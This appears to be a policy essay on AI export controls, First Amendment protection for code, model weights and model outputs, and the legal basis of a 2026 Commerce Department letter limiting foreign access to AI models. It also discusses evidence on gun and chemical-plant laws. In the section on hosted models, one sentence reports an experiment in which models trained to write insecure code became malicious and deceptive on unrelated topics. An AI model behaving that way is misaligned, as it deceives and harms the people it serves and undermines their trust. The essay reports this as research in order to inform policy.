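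Murphy and Morral (2026) warn in *Challenges and Prospects for Estimating Joint Effects of Gun Policies* that when outcomes are rare, effects that pass a significance test may be exaggerated or even have the wrong sign. This is a reason for caution about Lundberg's estimate as well as about the studies that found nothing. Everytown Research, which campaigns for bans, reports that mass shootings with assault weapons or high-capacity magazines have 400 per cent more victims. That figure also calls for caution, because a killer who wants many victims is more likely to choose such a weapon, so the comparison can't show how many victims the weapon itself added.

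The best objection to the ban is that it has little effect on overall gun violence. A 2004 study funded by the Justice Department, which NRA-ILA quotes, predicted that the effects of renewing it would be "small at best", and perhaps too small to measure. Public mass shootings account for less than 1 per cent of American gun homicides, so a law could prevent a third of these shootings and leave the national murder rate almost unchanged.

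The evidence is somewhat better for laws that vet the buyer. In its final review, RAND is more confident than before that requiring a permit to buy a gun may reduce homicides. The Rockefeller Institute of Government (2021) found that permits also showed promise against mass public shootings, and that magazine bans showed promise in reducing the number of victims, but it found no causal link between assault weapon bans and the rate of such shootings. Homicides are common, and states adopted permit laws at different times, so researchers have far more to compare.

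### Telling a needed law from an obsolete one

Since quiet years reveal so little, a legislature has to judge a restriction mainly by how it is supposed to work. Earlier, h stood for the amount by which a law lowers the yearly probability of a disaster. It can be broken into three parts:

h = a × s × b

Here a is the yearly chance that somebody would cause the disaster if nothing stopped them. The second factor, s, is the probability that this person can't get an equivalent item from a source the law doesn't cover, and b is the probability that the law then stops them. A law becomes obsolete if any of the three falls close to zero, even if the technology is just as dangerous as before.

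A threat with a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year and a cost of $10 billion carries expected losses of $1 billion a year. Suppose a law stops 80 per cent of the would-be attackers who have no other source of the capability. If 90 per cent of would-be attackers have no other source, the law prevents $720 million of expected losses a year. If foreign or free alternatives reduce that share to 5 per cent, it prevents $40 million. A law that costs $200 million a year would then no longer be worth its cost, even though the danger had not changed.

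For encryption, s had collapsed by 2000. For fast computers, s was falling because of clustering, though officials never established how far. For chemicals, s probably hasn't changed much since 2006, because progress in computing doesn't make a tank of chlorine easier to get. An attacker may still find a poorly guarded site abroad or make a smaller amount at home. The doubt about CFATS is over a and b, since nobody knows how many people would attack a plant or how many of those the inspections and vetting would stop. For assault weapons, a is plainly high, but s was weak because a killer could legally buy a similar rifle without the listed features, or a used magazine made before the ban.

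The AI restrictions differ in the same factors. If GPT-5.5 and Kimi 2.7 could do what Fable 5 did, then s was close to zero for Fable 5, and the controls on it achieved little, however dangerous its users were. For Mythos 5, s was probably high in June 2026, but it will fall sharply once somebody publishes an equivalent model. For chipmaking machines, s may stay high for years because few companies can build them.

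The way a law ended is weak evidence about any of these factors. CFATS expired even though the House supported it almost unanimously, and the assault weapons ban expired even though a Senate majority favored renewal. Neither law ended because Congress had reviewed the evidence and decided that the danger had passed. The encryption controls lasted well into the 1990s, and by then the agencies defending them could no longer keep strong ciphers from anyone determined to get one.

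A legislature that lifts a restriction can make the effects easier to measure. It can keep the duty to report thefts and suspicious orders after the licence requirement ends, which Congress did not do for chemical plants. If the law allows, it can lift the rule in some places or for some products first, so that they can be compared with those still restricted. It can also order the removal of whatever the old rule left behind. Website operators could have deleted export-grade ciphers in 2000 at almost no cost, but no agency was responsible for telling them to.

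## What the US Constitution and statutes allow

Courts can also strike down a law that violates the Constitution or an order that no statute authorises, however dangerous the restricted technology is. Critics raise both objections to restrictions on AI models. They say that the restrictions suppress speech, and that Congress never gave the Commerce Department power over the use of a model that stays on its developer's own computers.

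If a court accepts the objection about the Commerce Department's powers, Congress can resolve it by passing a new statute. Congress can't resolve a First Amendment violation that way, because the amendment forbids it to abridge "the freedom of speech".

### How courts review limits on speech

A prior restraint is a government ban on speech before anyone publishes it, and American courts rarely allow one. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers go on publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country or its people. Lawyers have since treated those words as the test for such a ban.

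A law that requires speakers to get a licence is also a prior restraint, but courts are more willing to accept it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) lists four safeguards that such a scheme normally needs: clear standards, prompt decisions, court review, and a burden on the government to justify each refusal. Scher works at the same institute as Peter Barnett, and both Mark and Scher want limits on dangerous models, so they have reason to look for a licensing scheme that judges would uphold.

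For other laws, the level of review depends on whether the law restricts speech and why. A ban on printing recipes for nerve gas restricts speech because of its content, while a limit on loudspeaker volume applies regardless of content.

| Level of review | When courts apply it | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| Classic prior restraint | An order forbids publication | Direct, immediate and irreparable damage |
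| Strict scrutiny | A law singles out speech for its content | A compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule |
| Intermediate scrutiny | A law burdens speech for some other reason | An important interest and a rule that does not restrict much more speech than necessary |
| Rational basis | A law does not restrict speech | A legitimate aim and a plausible way of pursuing it |

The government usually loses under the first two tests and nearly always wins under the last. Much of the legal argument about AI models is therefore about which test applies.

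### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 Howard Morland, a journalist with no security clearance, used public sources and interviews to work out roughly how a hydrogen bomb operates. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The government argued that the article contained Restricted Data, the legal category for nuclear secrets, and asked a federal court to stop publication.

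Judge Robert Warren blocked the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he didn't believe readers could build one at home from it. He also reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would infringe the magazine's rights, while wrongly allowing it might contribute to a nuclear war.

The injunction lasted about six months. Another Wisconsin newspaper then printed a letter containing much of the same information, the government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article. No appeals court ruled on whether Warren was right.

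*United States v. The Progressive* is weak authority for restricting AI because it is one trial judge's preliminary decision and concerned a weapon whose power nobody disputed. It also shows how easily an injunction against publishing information can fail, since a single publication elsewhere made this one pointless.

### Encryption code

Two of the lawsuits that put pressure on the encryption controls in the 1990s were about whether computer code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, both as a paper and as source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The State Department told him he needed an arms exporter's licence.

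In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for Bernstein by two votes to one. The majority found that cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to one another, much as mathematicians use equations. It held that the licensing system, by then run by the Commerce Department, was an unconstitutional prior restraint because officials had almost unlimited discretion, applications that reached the President had no deadline for a decision, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

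The judges stressed that much software is not expressive. The majority gave no opinion on object code, the version of a program that a machine runs, because Snuffle did not involve any. Mark and Scher incorrectly write that the court denied protection to object code. The Ninth Circuit later withdrew the decision so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did. *Bernstein* therefore binds no court, though lawyers still cite its reasoning.

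Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on a website for his course on computers and the law. The Commerce Department told him that he could export a printed book chapter containing such code without a licence but needed one for the same code in electronic form. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code even though code is also functional. It added that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it, which points to intermediate scrutiny. The export rules had changed by then, so the court sent the case back without deciding whether they were constitutional. *Junger* is still binding in Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

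A third case, *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, is more useful to the government. A hackers' magazine had posted a program that unlocked encrypted DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that the program had some expressive content but upheld an order against posting it, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

### Printable guns

In 2013 Defense Distributed, a company in Texas, posted files that let anyone with a 3D printer make a plastic pistol. Because foreigners could download the files, the State Department told the company to remove them while officials decided whether it needed an export licence. The company complied and later sued. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the rules during the lawsuit because it held that the possible harm to national security outweighed the temporary loss to the company. The court did not decide whether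 the files were speech.

The first Trump administration settled the case in 2018 by agreeing to allow publication, and several states sued to stop it. In 2020 the government moved most of the files to the Commerce Department's control, under a rule that still requires a licence to post a file that a machine can use directly to make a gun. The Ninth Circuit let this transfer go ahead in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such changes to the Munitions List. Again, no court decided whether the files were speech.

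New Jersey had meanwhile made it a crime to give printable gun files to anyone in the state who isn't a licensed manufacturer. Defense Distributed challenged the law, but the trial court dismissed the case. The Third Circuit upheld the dismissal in early 2026, in what appears to be the latest ruling. The court reasoned that the First Amendment doesn't protect code merely because it is code, and that a judge has to consider what the particular files do and how people use them. It found that the company had not shown that its files expressed anything.

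### Publishing AI research

A paper describing a cheaper way to train a model is plainly speech, as Mark and Scher accept. They think a court might protect company research somewhat less than university research, but they expect any order against publication to count as a classic prior restraint. Barnett's proposal to restrict research into efficient training would face the test for prior restraints if officials enforced it by blocking the publication of papers.

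The government would probably fail the test, because the harm from publishing a training method is hard to describe as direct or immediate. The method does no damage until somebody collects the chips, builds a dangerous model and misuses it or loses control of it. In September 2025, Mark and Scher thought the government lacked evidence of AI's destructive power comparable to its evidence about nuclear weapons. Officials now have better evidence that models can attack computer networks, but that doesn't prove that a particular paper would cause an attack.

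Congress couldn't avoid the problem by declaring AI research classified from the moment it is created. The Pentagon Papers were already classified, and the government still had to persuade a judge to stop newspapers from publishing them. The government has much more power over people who have agreed to secrecy, such as its employees, contractors and anyone who accepts a security clearance. The Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against a former CIA officer in 1980.

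### Publishing weights

Weights are harder to classify. Mark and Scher think courts would probably protect the programs people write to train and run a model, because engineers read, discuss and teach them. They think weights probably fall outside the First Amendment, because a large model may have trillions of them, nobody discusses them individually, and they serve as instructions to a machine.

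They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans include both decorative and structural parts. Engineers use the plans for the lift shafts to communicate ideas, but a city can still regulate the shafts. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, had already made the same distinction between source code and weights.

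One weakness of the argument from readability is that nobody can read the numbers in a music file either, yet a government that banned the file would be restricting music. Supporters of regulation can reply that a music file plays the song its composer wrote, whereas weights produce whatever a user asks for, including things the developer never thought of. A Lawfare essay argues instead that language models are models of expressive activity and so have a clear claim to count as "pure speech", which would bring strict scrutiny, though it concedes that this is contestable.

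The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, also sees AI as protected expression. John Coleman, its legislative counsel, told The National that people who develop and use AI keep their rights to share and receive information, to speak anonymously and not to have the government compel their speech. He was talking about AI in general, so FIRE's position doesn't settle whether a file of weights is itself speech. A developer could have a right to publish its ideas about a model but not the model itself.

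Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. This is sensible advice even for someone who agrees with Mark and Scher. Written standards, a deadline and a right to go to court would add some cost and delay. But if Congress left them out and a judge later decided that weights were speech, the judge could strike down the whole licensing system, and developers could then publish weights that could not be taken back.

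The case law fits Mark and Scher's conclusion slightly better than the pure-speech view. Weights resemble printable gun files more than they resemble Snuffle, because people obtain them mainly to make a machine do something. Weights are also harder to read than gun files, which an engineer can open to study the shape of each part. *Corley* suggests that even if weights have some expressive content, courts could apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts them because of what the model can do. A carefully written law could survive that scrutiny.

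Mark and Scher also rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop an American group from training two designated terrorist organisations in peaceful dispute resolution. The Court accepted that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence. Mark and Scher argue that publishing a model could help terrorists in a similar way. But the ruling covered only help that people coordinate with a terrorist group or give under its direction, not independent speech, and a developer that publishes weights for everyone is not coordinating with such a group.

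Whether a capability is already available elsewhere matters in court as well as in policy. A judge applying strict scrutiny asks whether a rule restricts too much speech or too little to serve its purpose. If an equally capable Chinese model is free to download, a ban on publishing an American one burdens the American developer without keeping the capability from anyone.

### Selling access to a hosted model

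Customers of a hosted model receive its answers but not its weights. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, Barthold (2026) argues that the First Amendment protects these answers because Americans have a right to receive ideas regardless of the source, and because developers exercise editorial control when they choose training data, set a model's aims and design its safeguards. The Supreme Court recognised a similar editorial right for social media companies in 2024.

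The Supreme Court has long recognized a right to receive ideas. In 1965 it struck down a law that required Americans to ask the post office in writing before it would deliver foreign communist propaganda. The decision rested on the readers' rights, not the foreign authors'. On this reasoning, a court could rule on users' right to receive a machine's output without deciding whether the machine itself has speech rights.

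Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* disputes part of this. A model may tell a user that Paul is the best Beatle even though nobody at the company that made it believes this, so the answer isn't well understood as one human communicating with another. The article still accepts that some laws on AI outputs could be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher take the middle position that a court would protect what a person writes with a model's help, as with any other tool, without treating the model as a speaker.

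A licence to sell access would then need the four safeguards, unless a judge found that it had nothing to do with content. That finding would depend on the tests a model had to pass. Testing whether a model can break into a network measures what it does, but testing whether it will explain how to make a pathogen measures what it says, so Mark and Scher expect that a court might apply strict scrutiny to the second test. They also describe an experiment in which some models trained to write insecure code became malicious and deceptive on unrelated subjects. If a government made developers retrain a model for safety, it could therefore accidentally change the model's other answers, and critics could call the result censorship.

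The government can win cases of this kind. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, applied intermediate scrutiny, and accepted that Congress had good reason to worry about China's access to Americans' data. However, Congress had debated and passed that law, which allowed a court challenge before it took effect.

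Lutnick's letter to Anthropic of 12 June had none of those features. If access to a model is speech, the letter looks much like the licensing system in *Bernstein*, with no published standards, no deadline and no explanation. Its focus on foreigners helps the government only in part, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no First Amendment rights. Foreigners living in the United States do, and so does an American company that wants to speak to either group.

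### The two grounds for the June letter

Lutnick's letter relied on two legal provisions. The first was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The section lists a notice to a particular person as one way to impose such a control, which supports Commerce's choice of a letter. But it covers technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies and public comment. A challenger could ask whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been through that process.

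The second ground was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which lets Commerce tell a company that it needs a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries including China and Russia. Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for worrying about such services, but finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that the letter didn't identify any military-intelligence use for the models.

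In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) called the government's authority "plausible" but found the facts unclear. He wrote three days after the letter, before Bloomberg published its text, so he couldn't consider that the order applied to everyone while the rule covered only certain countries.

### Whether using a model is an export

Both grounds require an export or a similar transfer. When a customer in Paris used Fable 5, Anthropic's computers processed the customer's question and sent back an answer, but Anthropic didn't send the model's weights anywhere.

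Until June, Commerce had treated this kind of service as outside its rules. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which were still on its website in the summer, the department said letting someone use software remotely is not an export if they receive no technology or source code. Under the EAR, giving access to foreigners inside the United States counts as an export only if it involves a "release" of technology or source code. Commerce explained in 2016 that a release has to reveal the technology, so potential access isn't enough. Harvard Law Review concludes that treating Fable 5's answers as a release of the model is "a considerable stretch".

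The part of the letter about Anthropic's own foreign employees had a firmer basis than the part about customers. Some of those employees could work directly with the weights, and giving a foreign engineer the weights is probably a release.

Customers can extract a model's abilities by distillation, as Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing, but that possibility is a weak reason for Commerce to treat a conversation with the model as a release. Harvard Law Review points out that under the EAR, sharing an ordinary program's object code with a foreigner inside the country is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct source code from it with enough effort.

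Harvard Law Review describes another theory, suggested by Rozenshtein, that a single answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to make a controlled item. A detailed answer about building a missile guidance system would be a good example, and Anthropic would clearly have released it to the user. This theory could justify controls on particular answers, but it fits the June letter badly because the letter covered two whole models and named no controlled item that they would help anyone make.

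The House has also acted as though Commerce lacks this power. It passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department authority over remote access to controlled items. A court might give this little weight, since legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency already has. Commerce's November rule on rented chips also suggests that the department lacks the power, because the rule licenses the chips and not the rental.

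The EAR don't apply to most published software, so Anthropic could also have made the weaker argument that Fable 5 was published because it had been on general sale for three days. But customers had paid to use the model without receiving a copy, so Anthropic would have struggled to argue both that it had published the model and that it had never released it.

### Other powers the government could try

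ECRA also lets Commerce control services that Americans provide to foreign military intelligence agencies, even when those services involve no exports. Officials could probably use this power to stop Anthropic from serving a Chinese spy agency, but they would have much more trouble using it to block service to a British hospital.

The Treasury Department's sanctions reach further in one respect, because those against Russia already cover some cloud services. But the emergency-powers statute behind them contains the Berman Amendment, which bars the government from using the statute to restrict "informational materials". The makers of a language model would have a good argument that its answers qualify.

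Commerce could also write a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests that the department identify the technical abilities that worry it and place models with those abilities in a holding category that the EAR provide for newly controlled items. Developers would then know where the limit was, but Commerce would still have to explain how remote use counts as an export. Mark and Scher, who do not oppose licensing, think a lasting approval system needs a new statute, because courts expect clear authorization from Congress before an agency claims power over a question of great economic and political importance.

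### What a court could review

A company that thinks a federal agency has misread a statute would normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Since 2024, judges in such cases have decided what the statute means without deferring to the agency. ECRA prevents such suits over export controls by exempting the department's export control functions from the APA's provisions on court review.

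Challengers still have two narrower routes. They can bring a constitutional claim, because judges assume that Congress has left such claims open unless it clearly says otherwise. They can also argue that officials acted wholly outside their powers, but the Supreme Court said in 2025 that such claims rarely succeed.

*Changji Esquel v. Raimondo* (2022) shows how hard it is to challenge Commerce's decisions under ECRA. Commerce had put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List over alleged forced labour, and the company argued that ECRA didn't allow a listing for human rights reasons. The appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the listing because the company couldn't show, as required, that Commerce had clearly violated a specific command in the statute.

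A challenger to the June letter could therefore have the better reading of "release" and still lose. The letter's worldwide reach might look like a clearer excess of power, because Commerce's own regulations contain a limit to certain countries, but the department can amend those regulations quickly. Anthropic could also have kept serving its customers and raised these arguments if the government prosecuted it, but few executives would risk that when wilful violations carry prison terms.

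### Rulings so far

No court appears to have ruled on the June letter. Legion LegalTech, a California company that makes software for lawyers, sued in Washington on 23 June after its developers in Canada lost access to the models. Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Anthropic did not join the case. Legion dropped its claims soon after Commerce lifted the controls (Sawicki, 2026, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*).

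*The Progressive*, *Bernstein* and the first gun-file case also ended when the government backed down or changed its rules. Courts will sometimes decide a dispute that is already over if it is likely to recur and always ends too soon for a ruling, and an 18-day order might qualify. But a company whose product is back on sale has little reason to pay to continue the lawsuit. Commerce can therefore use the same legal theory again without any judge having approved it.

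Courts have ruled both for and against Anthropic in a separate dispute over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal judge in California called the label "illegal and baseless" and found that it was unlawful retaliation (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). A divided appeals court in Washington found the Pentagon justified in citing national security to exclude Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Neither ruling concerns export controls. But a company that could prove retaliation for its public statements would have a First Amendment claim against a letter like Lutnick's, even if weights and answers are not speech.
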